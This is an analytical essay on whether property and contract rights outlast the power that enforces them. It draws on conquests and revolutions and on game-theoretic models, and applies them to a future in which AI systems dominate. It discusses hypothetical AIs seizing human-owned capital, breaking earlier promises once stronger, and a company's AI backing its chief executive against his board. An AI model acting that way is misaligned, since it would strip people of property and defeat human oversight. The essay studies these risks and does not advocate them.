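# Do property rights and contracts survive a loss of power? The historical record and the case of advanced AI

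## What does it mean for an institution to outlive the power behind it?

Property and contract are institutions, meaning sets of rules that people expect one another to follow. Some power usually backs the rules, such as a king's soldiers or the courts and police of a modern state. When an invader wins a war, or a landed class loses control of the government, the new rulers inherit deeds, debts and leases that they did not create. Some have cancelled them, and others have gone on enforcing them for generations. Since at least 2009, a few economists and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have similarly asked whether owning a house or a share would still mean anything to a person if AI systems came to produce most of the economy's output and could defeat any human army.

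Some institutions need very little force. A diner in a crowded cafeteria can leave a book bag on a seat, fetch lunch, and count on finding the seat free. Econlib's *law is there to make disputants shut up…* (2006) gives this example alongside that of a driver on the Beltway, the ring road around Washington, who would be shocked to get a ticket for going 5 miles an hour over the limit because everyone else is going 15 over. The bag holds the seat without a statute because each diner expects the others to respect bags, while hardly any drivers obey a speed limit that has both a statute and a police force behind it. So a right's presence in the statute book is fairly weak evidence that anyone will honour it.

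### Property, contract and enforcement

In *Property and Political Power*, the philosopher Rutger Claassen defines property as a right against other people with respect to a thing, though in ordinary speech the word means the thing itself. On his definition, a hut on an island with one inhabitant becomes property only once there are others who must stay out of it. Lawyers, following the legal theorist A. M. Honoré, treat property as a bundle of rights to use the thing, manage it, take the income from it, sell it or give it away, and even destroy it. A ruler can therefore remove one right and leave the rest, as when a landlord may no longer raise the rent but still owns the flat.

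The thing owned can also be intangible, like a patent or a share in a company. A farmer with a rifle can hold a field for a while, but nobody can hold a share by force, because it consists entirely of claims that last only as long as directors, registrars and courts honour them.

A contract is a promise that someone will enforce. If a lender provides money today in exchange for repayment in five years, the borrower will be better off keeping the money on the day it is due. A lender who foresees this won't lend unless a third party will make the borrower repay. Within a country, the government enforces contracts, as the research group Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) notes, while between countries there is anarchy. States do keep treaties, but they have to rely on reputation and the threat of retaliation. The relationship between humans and AIs that could defeat them might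 be more like that between two states than between two citizens.

It helps to separate legal power, which is what the rules say someone may do or own, from actual power, which is what that person could enforce without the rules. *On Owning Galaxies*, an essay attacking the idea that human property will last, describes a case that shows the difference. The chief executive of an AI company has made a very powerful AI loyal to himself, and his board points out that it has the legal right to remove him. The board has all of the legal power but possibly none of the actual power, so he might not step down.

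### How ownership came apart from rule

Drawing on the historian Rafe Blaufarb, Claassen describes how the two kinds of power were combined in France before 1789. Land was held as fiefs, in a chain that ran from the Crown through several layers of lords to the tenants at the bottom. A tenant owed his lord dues, menial work and an oath of loyalty, and was subject to the lord's own civil and criminal court. From the sixteenth century, a Crown short of cash also sold public offices in the bureaucracy, the courts and the army, which buyers could resell, put in a dowry or pledge against a loan.

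In August 1789, weeks after the fall of the Bastille and with peasants rioting across the country, the National Assembly decreed that it "completely abolishes the feudal system". Among other things, the decree's nineteen articles ended serfdom, noble and Church privileges, manorial courts and ground rents. Blaufarb reads this as a constitutional act more than an economic one. The revolutionaries wanted to strip property of political power and end private ownership of that power. Carrying this out was legally very difficult, because lords and tenants had competing claims to the same land and someone had to work out which of the old dues were rent and which derived from lordship.

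Before France separated property from public power, a lord's court and dues were a large part of his property, so it made little sense to ask whether that property could survive the loss of his power. Afterwards, a noble could lose every public function and still own his fields.

He also now depended on somebody else to protect them. The political scientist Jeffrey Winters, whose work Claassen sets beside Blaufarb's, describes this as a bargain in which rich people who once ruled directly, or hired armed men, give up their weapons and leave the defence of their property to an impersonal state. On this account, modern owners, even billionaires, normally have no private force behind their property.

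That precedent is less comforting than it looks for humans living among stronger AIs because, as Winters also describes, the American rich kept a hold on the state that guarded them. The constitution took the printing of money and bankruptcy law away from the individual states, where debtors had influence. It also created a Senate to represent large landholders and a Supreme Court not directly accountable to the people. Claassen adds that any wealth beyond what its owner needs to live on can buy political influence, and he quotes the legal philosopher Morris Cohen's line that "dominion over things is also imperium over our fellow human beings". The modern rich gave up their arms but kept a good deal of their power, so their history is weaker evidence that property would be safe for owners who had lost both.

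### What can survive, and how a right ends

When people ask whether property "survived" a conquest or a revolution, they may mean the legal title, the value of what is owned, or the physical safety of the owner. Often some of these survive and others don't. With 7 per cent inflation, a bondholder who receives every instalment on time still has full title after ten years, but the payments buy half of what they did. A factory owner whose plant the state seizes without payment may live to old age, poor and unharmed. When someone murders a rich man, his estate passes to his heirs in the ordinary way, with title and value intact. People discussing AI can easily forget this last possibility, but a share register could in principle be in good order after everyone listed on it had died.

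The right itself can end by abolition, by selective expropriation or by erosion. Abolition removes a whole class of rights for everyone, as the decree of 1789 did with feudal dues. The Bolsheviks went much further between 1918 and 1921, as Guive Assadi recounts in *The case for AI property rights* (last edited in January 2026). They nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned the peasants' produce and eliminated private trade, and their 1919 platform promised steps towards abolishing money. Lenin retreated from these policies within a few years.

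Selective expropriation means taking one group's property while everyone else's stays secure. In the 1830s the United States government took land the Cherokees held under treaty and sent them to what is now Oklahoma, while American courts kept upholding white citizens' deeds. The government did this without giving up the institution of property, which is why the possibility matters so much in the argument about AI.

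Erosion leaves the right on the books and drains what it is worth, through inflation, taxes, procedure or faster growth elsewhere. Faster growth is the least familiar of these, and a little arithmetic helps. If a family's holdings grow at a yearly rate $r$ while all wealth together grows at $g$, then after $t$ years the family's share of the total has changed by the factor

$$\left(\frac{1+r}{1+g}\right)^t.$$

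After ten years with $r$ at 5 per cent and $g$ at 30 per cent, the family has about 12 per cent of the share it began with. It is also about 63 per cent richer, if prices don't change. Whether it has lost anything depends on what it wants to buy. It has done well if it wants manufactured goods that keep getting cheaper, but much richer bidders may outbid it for the land or energy it needs.

Something similar happened to landed wealth. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) points out that capital meant land, mostly farmland, until industrialisation changed what the word referred to. This change could hurt landowners even if they kept all their land.

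### The same question about AI

The economist Robin Hanson made the optimistic case in *Prefer Law to Values* in 2009, after a workshop where two dozen people mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. He thought they had missed the main point. Someone forced to move abroad, he argued, would choose a country by whether she could prosper there and whether the law kept theft and violence in check, not by how its people answered surveys about their values. By his reasoning, while robots are roughly as capable as people, humans should want them to be able and law-abiding, since such robots make good trading partners. Once robots are vastly more capable, humans are like retirees choosing where to settle. They have little to sell and mostly need neighbours who respect their property. Their savings would be a "retirement income" that buys a comfortable, though perhaps not central,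 place in a very rich world.

As Hanson states, the argument requires the robots to keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with us. If they do, they have their own reasons to maintain it, but the post does not show that they would use the same law. The comparison with retirees is also less close than it sounds, because retirees vote, have working children, and live among younger people who expect to grow old. An AI might have no such stake in how the law treats humans.

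In the comments, one reader asked why engineers who could make robots obey the law would not also give them other values. Another accepted the goal of shared law but said that such law must also prevent any single party from gathering all the power. Hanson defended his position in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, arguing that people already use trade, contract, law and treaties to live peacefully with strangers, who need only be similar enough to use the same methods.

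*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an early response to Hanson, begins with the calculation a stronger party would seem to face. It should take the property if its value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeds the value of anything the owner might produce with it. What the owner might produce can be worth a lot for a worker but is close to zero for a retiree, so the decision to take a retiree's property depends almost entirely on the cost of stealing it. The post describes a shift from thinking Hanson's claim unlikely to finding it somewhat more plausible, which is roughly the view many readers of this debate seem to reach.

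The subject came up again in discussions of inequality. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, the blogger Scott Alexander responded to an essay arguing that, if humanity survives superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), today's wealth inequality would freeze in place. AI would do all the work, including founding companies, and everyone would get equally good investment advice, so nobody could overtake anyone else.

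On 29 December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that after full automation, without heavy redistribution, almost everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest at the transition, or to their heirs. In a note promoting the essay, Patel wrote of investors' descendants "controlling all the galaxies".

The galaxies got most of the attention, and within the week Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, had collected the reactions in *Dos Capital*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, compared human title deeds to an index card reading "I OWN YOU", written in crayon and waved at the sea. Oliver Habryka objected that property had certainly not been robust to changes of this size in the past, a claim the historical record can test. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's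 *AI and the Human Condition*, found it odd that such capable AI would still be under human control and subject to the property law of 2025. On the other side, Assadi argued that AIs that owned property would have reason to leave everyone else's alone, and Alexander, in the comments under *On Owning Galaxies*, defended the survival of property as one possible scenario among many.

Trammell and Patel said they aimed only to explore what follows for inequality if AI makes capital the driver of growth. But they also advise readers who want a share of the future to start accumulating capital as early as possible, which is poor advice unless the ownership lasts. Mowshowitz listed the unstated conditions their conclusion depends on, which correspond roughly to title, value and safety: claims must hold at any scale, humans must remain the main holders of capital, and the universe must go on supporting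 human life.

Writers also disagree about how much actual power humans would keep. Trammell and Patel suggest that power can come from being needed for production or from being able to destroy, and that the ability to destroy might stay widely spread after human labour has lost its value. Mowshowitz expects the human share of both to go to zero. In this report, AI dominance means that AIs produce most output and could defeat human forces, so humans would lose the first source of power and most of the second.

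Policy proposals already depend on whether property rights can outlive the power that enforces them. On Patel's podcast in June 2026, the economist Alex Imas worried that people who live on a government cheque are at the mercy of whoever holds office, and thought an ownership stake in capital would be safer. He is probably right if the threat is an elected government that wants to cut spending, but the stake is worth no more than the cheque under a successor that doesn't recognise the share register. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a survey by economists published in September, acknowledges that a sufficiently capable AI may disregard human property rights, seize all physical capital and set human incomes wherever it likes, "potentially at zero". Its comparison of taxes assumes that this does not happen.

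## Why would a new ruler keep the old law?

A conqueror who can seize every field in a province may still earn more by leaving the farmers where they are and taxing the harvest. This is the best-known reason for a new ruler to keep existing property rights and courts. There are others, but each reason holds only under certain conditions, some of which would probably fail under AI dominance.

### Revenue

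The economist Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) starts with China in the 1920s, when warlords ran much of the country, taxed people heavily and kept much of the money. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, was known for using his army against bandits. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits, which was puzzling because he stole from them every year, while the bandits soon moved on.

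Olson argues that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, since the next bandit will take it. People in his path therefore have little reason to produce. Olson compares a stationary bandit, who holds one territory and keeps other thieves out, to a rancher who waters his cattle. Because he will take a share of every future harvest, he does better to leave people enough to make work worthwhile and to stop anyone from killing or maiming his taxpayers.

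Suppose the subjects produce $100(1-t)$ a year when the ruler takes a fraction $t$ of their output. His revenue is

$$R(t) = 100\,t\,(1-t),$$

which peaks at $t = \tfrac{1}{2}$. Output is then 50 and he collects 25. If he took 60 per cent he would collect only 24. At a 10 per cent discount rate, meaning that he values 100 now the same as 110 in a year, an endless income of 25 a year is worth 250 today. If he could instead seize everything his subjects own for a single gain of 60, after which they would produce nothing, he should leave their titles alone.

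A ruler's restraint depends on how long he expects to last. Three years of taxes are worth 62 today and two years only 43, so a ruler who expects to fall within two years gains more by seizing property. Olson's general rule is that such a ruler gains by confiscating any asset that will yield less in tax during his tenure than it is worth. He also gains by repudiating his debts and printing money. An AI that expected to rule indefinitely would have more reason for restraint.

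Taxation would raise much less if the ruler's subjects produced little. If output fell to a tenth of its old level, the best tax rate would still be one half, but it would raise only 2.5 a year, worth 25 today, which is less than the 60 from seizure. Seizure yields more once output drops below 24 per cent of its old level. This assumes that the loot keeps its value, which seems right for land, energy and machines that somebody else can use. Olson argues that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves for a similar reason, because a captive could not produce enough beyond his own subsistence to make guarding him worthwhile.

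Humans might still own very productive capital, such as a data centre run by AIs, and the ruler could tax the income. But Olson's ruler limits taxes because heavy taxes discourage people from working and investing. If AIs do the work and decide what to build next, the ruler has to preserve the AIs' incentives, and could take the capital from its human owners without losing any output.

Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on an economics blog, objects that Olson's ruler behaves like a profit-maximiser but real stationary bandits such as Stalin and Mao did not. Olson had already argued that Stalin fit his theory, because Stalinist regimes took a larger share of output for their own purposes than any others had. Even if Olson was right, Stalin got that revenue while eliminating most private property in land and industry. A ruler who wants as much revenue as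 possible may therefore believe that the old law stands in the way.

Olson gives the ruler a reason to pay for courts. An economy reaches its full income only if someone enforces long-term loans and other contracts impartially. A ruler who takes half of all output gains from spending more on this enforcement as long as each extra dollar adds more than two dollars of output. But this doesn't require him to keep the old courts or the old owners. A conqueror could give the fields to his soldiers and tax them instead.

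### Knowledge

To tax a province, a ruler needs to know who farms which field, what it yields and who owes what to whom. The old regime's registers, clerks and judges already have most of this information. If the conqueror in the example started over and collected nothing for two years, he would lose 43 of his 250, not counting the cost of surveyors. People might also hide what they own once they learn that a new register will be used to tax them.

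There is much less theory on this than on revenue. The economist Jack Hirshleifer remarks in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989) that even a victor who meets no resistance will find it costly to locate and extract all the possible spoils.

The advantage lasts only until the new ruler has its own records and trained officials. AIs could reach that point very quickly, since they could copy a digital land register in minutes and would hardly need the clerks. Good records also make seizure easier. A conqueror in a country without registers has to search for hidden grain and silver, whereas a modern share register already lists what there is to take and who holds it.

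### Convention

The book bag in the cafeteria holds a seat although nobody collects revenue from it. Biologists explain similar behaviour in animals with the hawk-dove game. Two players want something worth $V$, and each may fight like a hawk or back down like a dove. If both fight, the winner takes $V$ and the loser suffers an injury costing $C$. Between equals, each wins half the time, which gives these average payoffs, with the figures for $V = 10$ and $C = 30$ in brackets:

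| Your choice | The other fights | The other backs down |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | $(V-C)/2$ (−10) | $V$ (10) |
| Back down | 0 (0) | $V/2$ (5) |

When players ignore ownership and $V$ is less than $C$, in the stable outcome each player fights with probability $V/C$ (*Heuristics Facilitates the Evolution of Transitive Inference and Social Hierarchy*). Here that probability is one third, so one meeting in nine ends in a fight and the average payoff is 3.3.

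In 1976 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker studied a "bourgeois" strategy, in which a player fights when it is the owner and backs down when it is the intruder. Two such players never fight. If each is the owner half the time, which *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics* describes as the standard assumption, their average payoff is 5. Against a bourgeois opponent, a player who always fights would average 0, winning 10 as owner and losing 10 as intruder, and one who always backs down would average 2.5. Neither gains by switching, so the convention is stable as long as the value of the prize, $V$, is less than the harm from losing a fight, $C$. This holds without police and even if the players produce nothing.

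The opposite rule, under which intruders fight and owners give way, is just as stable in theory. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* notes that this rule is almost nonexistent in nature, and that theorists can explain its absence only by assuming some further difference between owners and intruders, such as owners valuing the thing more. *Possession is nine tenths of the law* (2021) suggests that possession may be only one of many signals people could use to decide who gives way. If so, possession is a focal point, a rule people follow because each expects the others to. A successor could in principle adopt another, such as a rule that a machine belongs to whoever operates it.

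The evidence from animals is also weaker than it once looked. In a well-known experiment on speckled wood butterflies, whose males perch in patches of sunlight, a researcher netted the male holding a patch, waited for another to move in, and released the first. The newcomer always won. But the review *Game theory in biology* reports that later work did not confirm this. When an owner left for a while and another male took the patch, the old owner usually won it back after a contest in the air.

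Unequal strength can make the convention fail altogether. If the intruder wins a fight with probability $p$, attacking an owner who is sure to resist brings on average

$$pV-(1-p)C,$$

which is positive when $p$ exceeds $C/(V+C)$, or three quarters in the example. An intruder with a 95 per cent chance of winning gains 8 on average. The owner loses 28 on average by resisting and nothing beyond the property by giving way, so a sensible owner gives way, and the intruder takes the full 10 without a fight. *Game theory elucidates how competitive dynamics mediate animal social networks* describes a version in which the stronger side always wins and some players size up an opponent before deciding whether to be aggressive. For those players, strength has replaced ownership as the signal.

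The economists Eswaran and Neary suspect that ownership depended on strength from the start. They argue that people would not have evolved an innate sense of owning things that an owner has little or no advantage in securing. On their account, law came much later and formalised the outcomes of fights whose winners everyone could predict. If they are right, the old law is a rough record of who would have won, which is worrying for owners who would now lose.

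The assumption that everyone is an owner half the time also matters, because a player who expects to need the rule tomorrow gains something by obeying it today. A much stronger party, whose goods the weak could never threaten, is always the intruder, and obeying the rule only spares it a fight it would win. It might still hold back if breaking the rule against the weak made its own property less safe among its equals. Much of the optimistic case about AI rests on that possibility.

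### The cost of conflict

Even a certain winner has to spend something to win. Economists describe this with a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's effort into its chance of victory or its share of the prize. In the older version, which Hirshleifer credits to Gordon Tullock, success depends on the ratio of the two efforts, so a side that spends nothing loses everything as soon as the other side spends anything. Hirshleifer proposed that success might depend on the difference instead:

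$$p_1=\frac{1}{1+e^{k(C_2-C_1)}}.$$

Here $p_1$ is the first side's share, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are now the two sides' efforts, and $k$ measures how much an advantage in force matters. A side that makes no effort keeps $1/(1+e^{kC_2})$, which is small but never zero. Hirshleifer thinks this version suits conflicts with places to hide, poor information, and a victor who gets tired or distracted.

In one of his examples, the prize is worth 400 to the first side and 100 to the second, and $k$ is 0.04. The first side spends about 66. The second does best to spend nothing, and it still keeps 6.7 per cent of the prize. The first side stops there because taking the rest would require spending more than the rest is worth to it.

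That remainder depends heavily on the resources the first side needs to use force. If the same effort took a tenth as much of its resources, the formula implies that it would keep taking property until the second side had about 0.6 per cent left. An AI that could copy itself and build cheap drones might need very few resources. The 6.7 per cent can also mean either a secure fifteenth of the property or a one-in-fifteen chance of keeping all of it, which are very different prospects for an owner. The loser keeps whatever the winner doesn't think is worth the effort of finding, and this can happen even if the old law does not survive.

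Hirshleifer argues in *The Paradox of Power* (1991) that poorer contenders often gain on richer ones because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into the struggle. The richer side pulls ahead only when conflict is decisive enough, meaning that a given advantage in force brings a large advantage in results. AI dominance seems to be a highly decisive case.

Keeping some ability to fight back can also be dangerous. The political scientist Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), points out that a state may prefer war if guarding against an opponent indefinitely would take more resources than trying to eliminate it. Human forces that could still do serious damage would increase the AIs' losses from a seizure, but the AIs would also have to keep spending resources to guard against those forces, and a single war could end that need. It is hard to say in general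 which effect would be larger.

### Promises by a party that is growing stronger

Humans will probably be stronger at first, so they could try to bargain for their property before AIs become dominant. But keeping its promise might stop being in an AI's interest just when humans came to rely on that promise.

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* shows how a shift in power can wreck an agreement that both sides want. War is wasteful, so there is always some peaceful division that both sides prefer to fighting. But a side that is gaining strength can demand more next year, and no higher authority exists to hold it to its promises. War can follow even if neither side misunderstands the other or is especially greedy. In Fearon's account, the declining side attacks mainly to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later, rather than because it fears a later attack.

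Powell gives the condition for this in a form that is easy to work through. Two sides divide an income of 1 a year. Either can start a war, which destroys a fraction $d$ of all present and future income and gives the winner the rest. The rising side's chance of winning will increase by $\Delta$ next year and then stay put. If both sides are patient, the declining side does better to fight now whenever

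$$\Delta(1-d)>d.$$

Suppose that war destroys a fifth of all income, that the rising side's chance of winning goes from 10 to 90 per cent, and that each year's income counts for 95 per cent as much as the previous year's. If a year's income is 1, the whole stream is worth 20. The declining side can expect $0.9\times0.8\times20=14.4$ from fighting now. If it waits, the rising side will be able to get 0.72 a year by force, so the declining side can keep at most 0.28. Even if the declining side keeps all of the first year's income, waiting is worth only about 6.3.

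A binding agreement that gave the declining side 15 and the rising side 5 would suit both today, since the rising side can expect only 1.6 from an immediate war. A year later, war would be worth 14.4 to the rising side, which would then have a strong reason to break the agreement.

If the shift is slower, there may be no war. With a fifth of income at stake, the declining side gains by fighting only if the rising side's chance of winning jumps by more than 25 percentage points at once. Otherwise it does better to give up a little each year, though it still ends up with a share of no more than 0.28. So in a slow takeoff, where AI passes gradually from roughly human level to far beyond it, people might concede most of what they had without resistance making sense in any year. What they keep depends on how much a war would destroy and on whether they might win it. If AIs were sure to win and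 war destroyed 1 per cent of income, humans in the model would keep at most 1 per cent, which could still be a lot of money in a vast economy.

Long-term partners have a reason to keep their promises if each can punish the other for cheating. This common reply fails when cheating leaves the victim unable to punish. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers both prefer peace to a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of punishment deters neither, however long they expect to know each other, because the one who was shot couldn't retaliate. Nor would it deter a party that could permanently disarm the other side.

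Olson likewise argues that no judge can enforce an autocrat's promise if the autocrat can overrule every judge. He says there has never been a long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who all respected their subjects' property and contracts. He thinks property and contract rights became secure in England after 1689 because the civil wars had left no group able to defeat all the others. The groups' leaders settled for a Parliament that included them all, with independent judges and a Bill of Rights to protect them from one another. Each group had some power of its own, which humans under AI dominance would mostly lack.

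Fearon suggests that a rising side might benefit from giving up some of its new strength, since doing so could keep the other side from attacking. It has this incentive only while the other side can still attack, so humans would have to ask AIs for such a concession early. Fearon and Powell both treat each side's preferences as fixed. An AI that cared about keeping its word for its own sake would have less to gain by breaking it, but we can't use their models to predict whether AIs will care about this.

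### What economists know about persistence

Research on how institutions last gives only modest support to the idea that they survive out of habit. In *Institutional Change and Institutional Persistence*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2021) argue that economists and political scientists put too much emphasis on institutions staying the same. They argue that most institutions are constantly undergoing "path-dependent change", in which past choices shape the direction of change and the response to shocks. On this view, a property system that AIs inherited would probably influence whatever came next, but this is a much weaker prediction than that current owners would keep their property.

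Acemoglu and Robinson's *The Persistence and Change of Institutions in the Americas* offers an explanation of how economic rules can outlast political ones, using mainly the American South as its example. The example has limited application here, because Southern planters lost a war and their slaves but kept much of their land and soon regained a good deal of local power.

In a later paper, Acemoglu suggests that in periods of disruption, quite small existing differences can have amplified effects on how institutions develop. He draws a parallel between European colonialism, the spread of industrial technology and present decisions about AI. If he is right, details of the law just before AI becomes dominant could matter more than they would in stable times, though it is much harder to say which details.

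### Which of these reasons need productive people?

A ruler may refrain from seizing property so that it can tax what people produce. That reason disappears once they produce almost nothing, however long the ruler expects to stay in power.

People who contribute little to the economy can still have knowledge a new ruler needs. A retired clerk, for example, can know where the deeds are. But a ruler mostly wants local records to collect revenue or run an economy, so the need for local knowledge also becomes a weaker reason to keep the old law if the people in the records contribute little to either.

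A convention can hold between players who produce nothing, as long as they are fairly evenly matched or the stronger one would lose something elsewhere by breaking it. Similarly, an AI's fear that it might be the next to lose its property depends on how AIs see one another and hardly at all on what humans can produce.

What a ruler would lose in a conflict doesn't depend directly on production either. An idle population can hide its property, resist, or own too little to be worth the trouble. But in practice, people who produce nothing will find it hard to pay for weapons, and the threat of conflict protects them less as force gets cheaper.

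A promise can protect unproductive people as well as productive ones, as long as someone can enforce it or whoever made it wants to keep it.

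## What did conquerors do with the property of the conquered?

### Land left with its farmers

Arab armies took Iraq from the Sasanian Empire in the 630s, and their soldiers might have expected to divide up the Sawad, the farmland along the lower Tigris and Euphrates. Many Arab historians report that the caliph 'Umar refused to divide it. According to Campopiano's *State, Land Tax and Agriculture in Iraq from the Arab Conquest* (2012), he left the land to its inhabitants and charged them a land tax, *kharaj*, for the benefit of the whole Muslim community.

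Iraq had supplied a third of the Sasanian Empire's land tax (Encyclopaedia Iranica, *Iraq i. In the Late Sasanid and Early Islamic Eras*), and 'Umar's collectors reportedly raised 128 million dirhams a year from the Sawad. Campopiano estimates that about 12 million of this came from a poll tax on 500,000 non-Muslims, which leaves 116 million from crops. The new rulers acted much as Olson's stationary bandit would have. They changed the tax system very little and kept many of the *dehqans*, hereditary local landholders whose main duty under the Sasanians, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica, was probably to collect taxes from the peasants.

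The farmers' rights were narrower than ownership, at least in later legal theory. The eleventh-century jurist al-Mawardi held that people could sell the buildings and plants on land in the Sawad, but not the land itself. Later writers may also have simplified the story of 'Umar's decision. People at the top did much worse than the farmers, since the new state took over the estates of the royal family and of nobles who had died or fled. By about 680, a governor of Iraq was granting villages from state land in Persia to his own officials. Surrender agreements in western Persia often protected people from enslavement, but farther east Arab armies took many captives, some of whom ended up in the slave market at Basra.

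The Mongols apparently came closer to clearing conquered land. In about 1230, as they were completing their conquest of north China, some at the court of the Great Khan Ögedei proposed getting rid of the Chinese and turning their fields into pasture. Yelü Chucai, a Khitan adviser who had served the previous dynasty, estimated that taxes could instead bring in 500,000 ounces of silver, 80,000 bolts of silk and a large quantity of grain a year. Ögedei let him try, and the first year's receipts roughly matched the estimate.

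Assadi told this story to the podcaster Daniel Filan in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* and attributed it to *The Secret History of the Mongols*. It actually comes from Chinese texts, chiefly Yelü Chucai's tomb inscription and his biography in the official history of the Yuan dynasty, compiled around 1370. Tomb inscriptions praise the dead, so the story may exaggerate the massacre Yelü Chucai averted.

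Even if the story is accurate, his advice came too late for many people. A census in 1207 had counted around eight million households in north China, while Mongol officials in the mid-1230s counted fewer than two million. Some of the missing had fled south, hidden from the census or become dependants of Mongol commanders, but the wars clearly killed a huge number of people. The tax policy did not last. In 1239 a merchant named Abd al-Rahman offered to double the silver revenue, from 1.1 million ounces to 2.2 million, in return for the right to collect it, and Ögedei accepted over Yelü Chucai's objections. A tax collector on a short contract, much like Olson's ruler who expects to fall soon, has little reason to protect future revenue.

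### Mexico

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. By the final assault on the Aztec capital two years later, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, according to *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020). The Spaniards were far too few to run the country alone, so they kept much of the existing hierarchy.

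The emperor Moctezuma's family did well under Spanish rule. In 1526 Cortés granted Moctezuma's daughter Isabel the tribute and labour of the town of Tacuba, and descendants of her half-brother Pedro became Spanish counts. Assadi argues that the royal family was a focal point, because everybody already agreed on who the king was, and that the new rulers found it easier to use the family than to replace it.

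Tlaxcala, a city that had sheltered Cortés and fought beside him, kept much of its land and its own governing council. In 1535 the Crown promised never to hand the city over to a private lord. Assadi cites Tlaxcala as evidence that conquest need not mean expropriation, while Kokotajlo notes that the Spanish later betrayed their native allies and broke treaties to take control of the whole region. Both descriptions are fair. The Tlaxcalans lost their independence and owed the Crown a yearly tribute in maize, and Spanish ranchers encroached on their fields, but they were much better off than most of their neighbours.

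For most people in central Mexico, disease mattered more than any decision about property. Historians disagree widely about the size of the population before the conquest, but it may have fallen by 80 or 90 per cent within a century. As villages emptied, the Crown granted vacant land to Spaniards. Native communities sued, and in the 1590s the viceroy's government set up a special court to hear their cases. Even if a Spanish judge upheld a village's title, the village might have hardly anyone left to farm the land.

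### England after 1066

The old law survived the Norman conquest of England much better than the old landlords did. William of Normandy claimed to be the lawful heir of King Edward, who had died in January 1066, so he had good reason to present his rule as a continuation of Edward's. In the Kent Archaeological Society's *Articles of William I, 1066-1087 AD*, he orders that everyone should "hold the law of King Edward" on land and everything else, with some additions, and that the local hundred and shire courts should continue as before. The text survives in a Rochester manuscript from the 1120s and may not preserve William's own words.

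The evidence is better for London, where the original document survives. In The London Archives' *William Charter to the City of London*, from 1067, William promises the citizens the legal standing they had under Edward and adds that "every child shall be his father's heir". The charter gave the Londoners nothing new. They had surrendered peacefully, and they wanted above all an assurance that the king wouldn't interfere with inheritance.

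Landowners in the countryside fared very differently. Domesday Book, the survey William ordered in 1085, names the holders of about 29,000 pieces of property in 1066 and again in 1086. Baxter and Lewis have been working out who these people were, which is difficult because many of them had the same name. Their *Domesday Book and the Transformation of English Landed Society, 1066–1086* counts about 1,612 "English" landholders in 1086, with a combined net income of £6,234. That was about 8 per cent of the £76,817 a year that all the land in the survey was worth.

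That figure is high because it includes anyone who had lived in England under King Edward, even Bishop Osbern fitzOsbern, a Norman and William's cousin. It also includes £2,335 from fifteen bishops, abbots and other religious landholders, most of whom held their land through an office that William could give to a Norman when they died. Without them, the English share falls to about 5 per cent. Baxter and Lewis cite the historian Hugh Thomas, who put it at about 4 per cent.

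Historians disagree about how orderly the transfer was. Frank Stenton thought the king controlled it throughout, whereas Robin Fleming describes a "kleptocracy" in which Normans added to the king's grants by theft and intimidation. David Roffe, whose book is reviewed in *Domesday* (Reviews in History), argues that the handover was efficient mainly because the Normans preserved an old form of lordship that let a newcomer take over all the estates and rights of a particular English predecessor. The Domesday survey recorded disputes over only a small proportion of estates. On Roffe's account, the existing property system helped the conquerors share out what they had taken.

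The peasants mostly stayed where they were, though many lost freedom or status. Norman lords lived off the peasants' rents and labour and could not have replaced them. The Normans did not need the English landlords, because they could do the landlords' main work, fighting and governing, themselves.

The English landlords were also a threat to William. He seems to have let many survivors keep or buy back their estates at first, and he confiscated far more after the revolts of 1068 to 1070. He also had followers to reward, and they wanted land. Human owners would be somewhat safer than an English thegn (a landed noble) in 1070 if they couldn't revolt and the AIs ruling them had no followers to reward. But they would still resemble the thegns more than the peasants, because the thegns lived on income from property and the new rulers didn't need their work.

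### Treaties, allotments and land claims in the United States

In the early nineteenth century, American governments urged the Cherokees to take up modern farming, and by the 1820s many had. The Cherokees also had a written constitution, a newspaper, and federal treaties that guaranteed their remaining land in and around Georgia. Georgia wanted that land, especially after prospectors found gold there. The state declared that its laws applied in Cherokee country, barred Cherokees from testifying in court against white people, and surveyed the land to distribute it to white citizens by lottery.

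Georgia imprisoned a missionary for living among the Cherokees without a state licence. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court ruled in his case that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia ignored the ruling, President Andrew Jackson did nothing to enforce it, and the lottery went ahead. In the terms used earlier, the Cherokees had almost no actual power, even though they had about as much legal power as any court could have given them.

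The final seizure of Cherokee land still took the form of a sale. In December 1835 a small faction, without authority from the Cherokee government, signed a treaty that gave up all the eastern land for $5 million and territory in the west. More than 15,000 Cherokees signed a protest, but the Senate ratified the treaty by one vote. American soldiers rounded up Cherokees in 1838. About 16,000 were forced west, and the most common estimate is that about 4,000 of them died.

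The United States guaranteed the new land too. Under the Dawes Act of 1887, the federal government began dividing reservations into individual plots, typically 160 acres for the head of a family, and selling the rest as surplus. Many of the law's supporters believed that private property would protect Indians and help them prosper. The Cherokees were exempt until 1898, when Congress extended the policy to them. An owner who received full title to a plot could sell it, mortgage it or lose it for unpaid taxes, and a great many did. Indian landholdings fell by nearly two thirds, from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934. Bringing these owners into the conquerors' property system did them more harm than good, because outsiders could buy up individual plots much more easily than land a tribe held in common.

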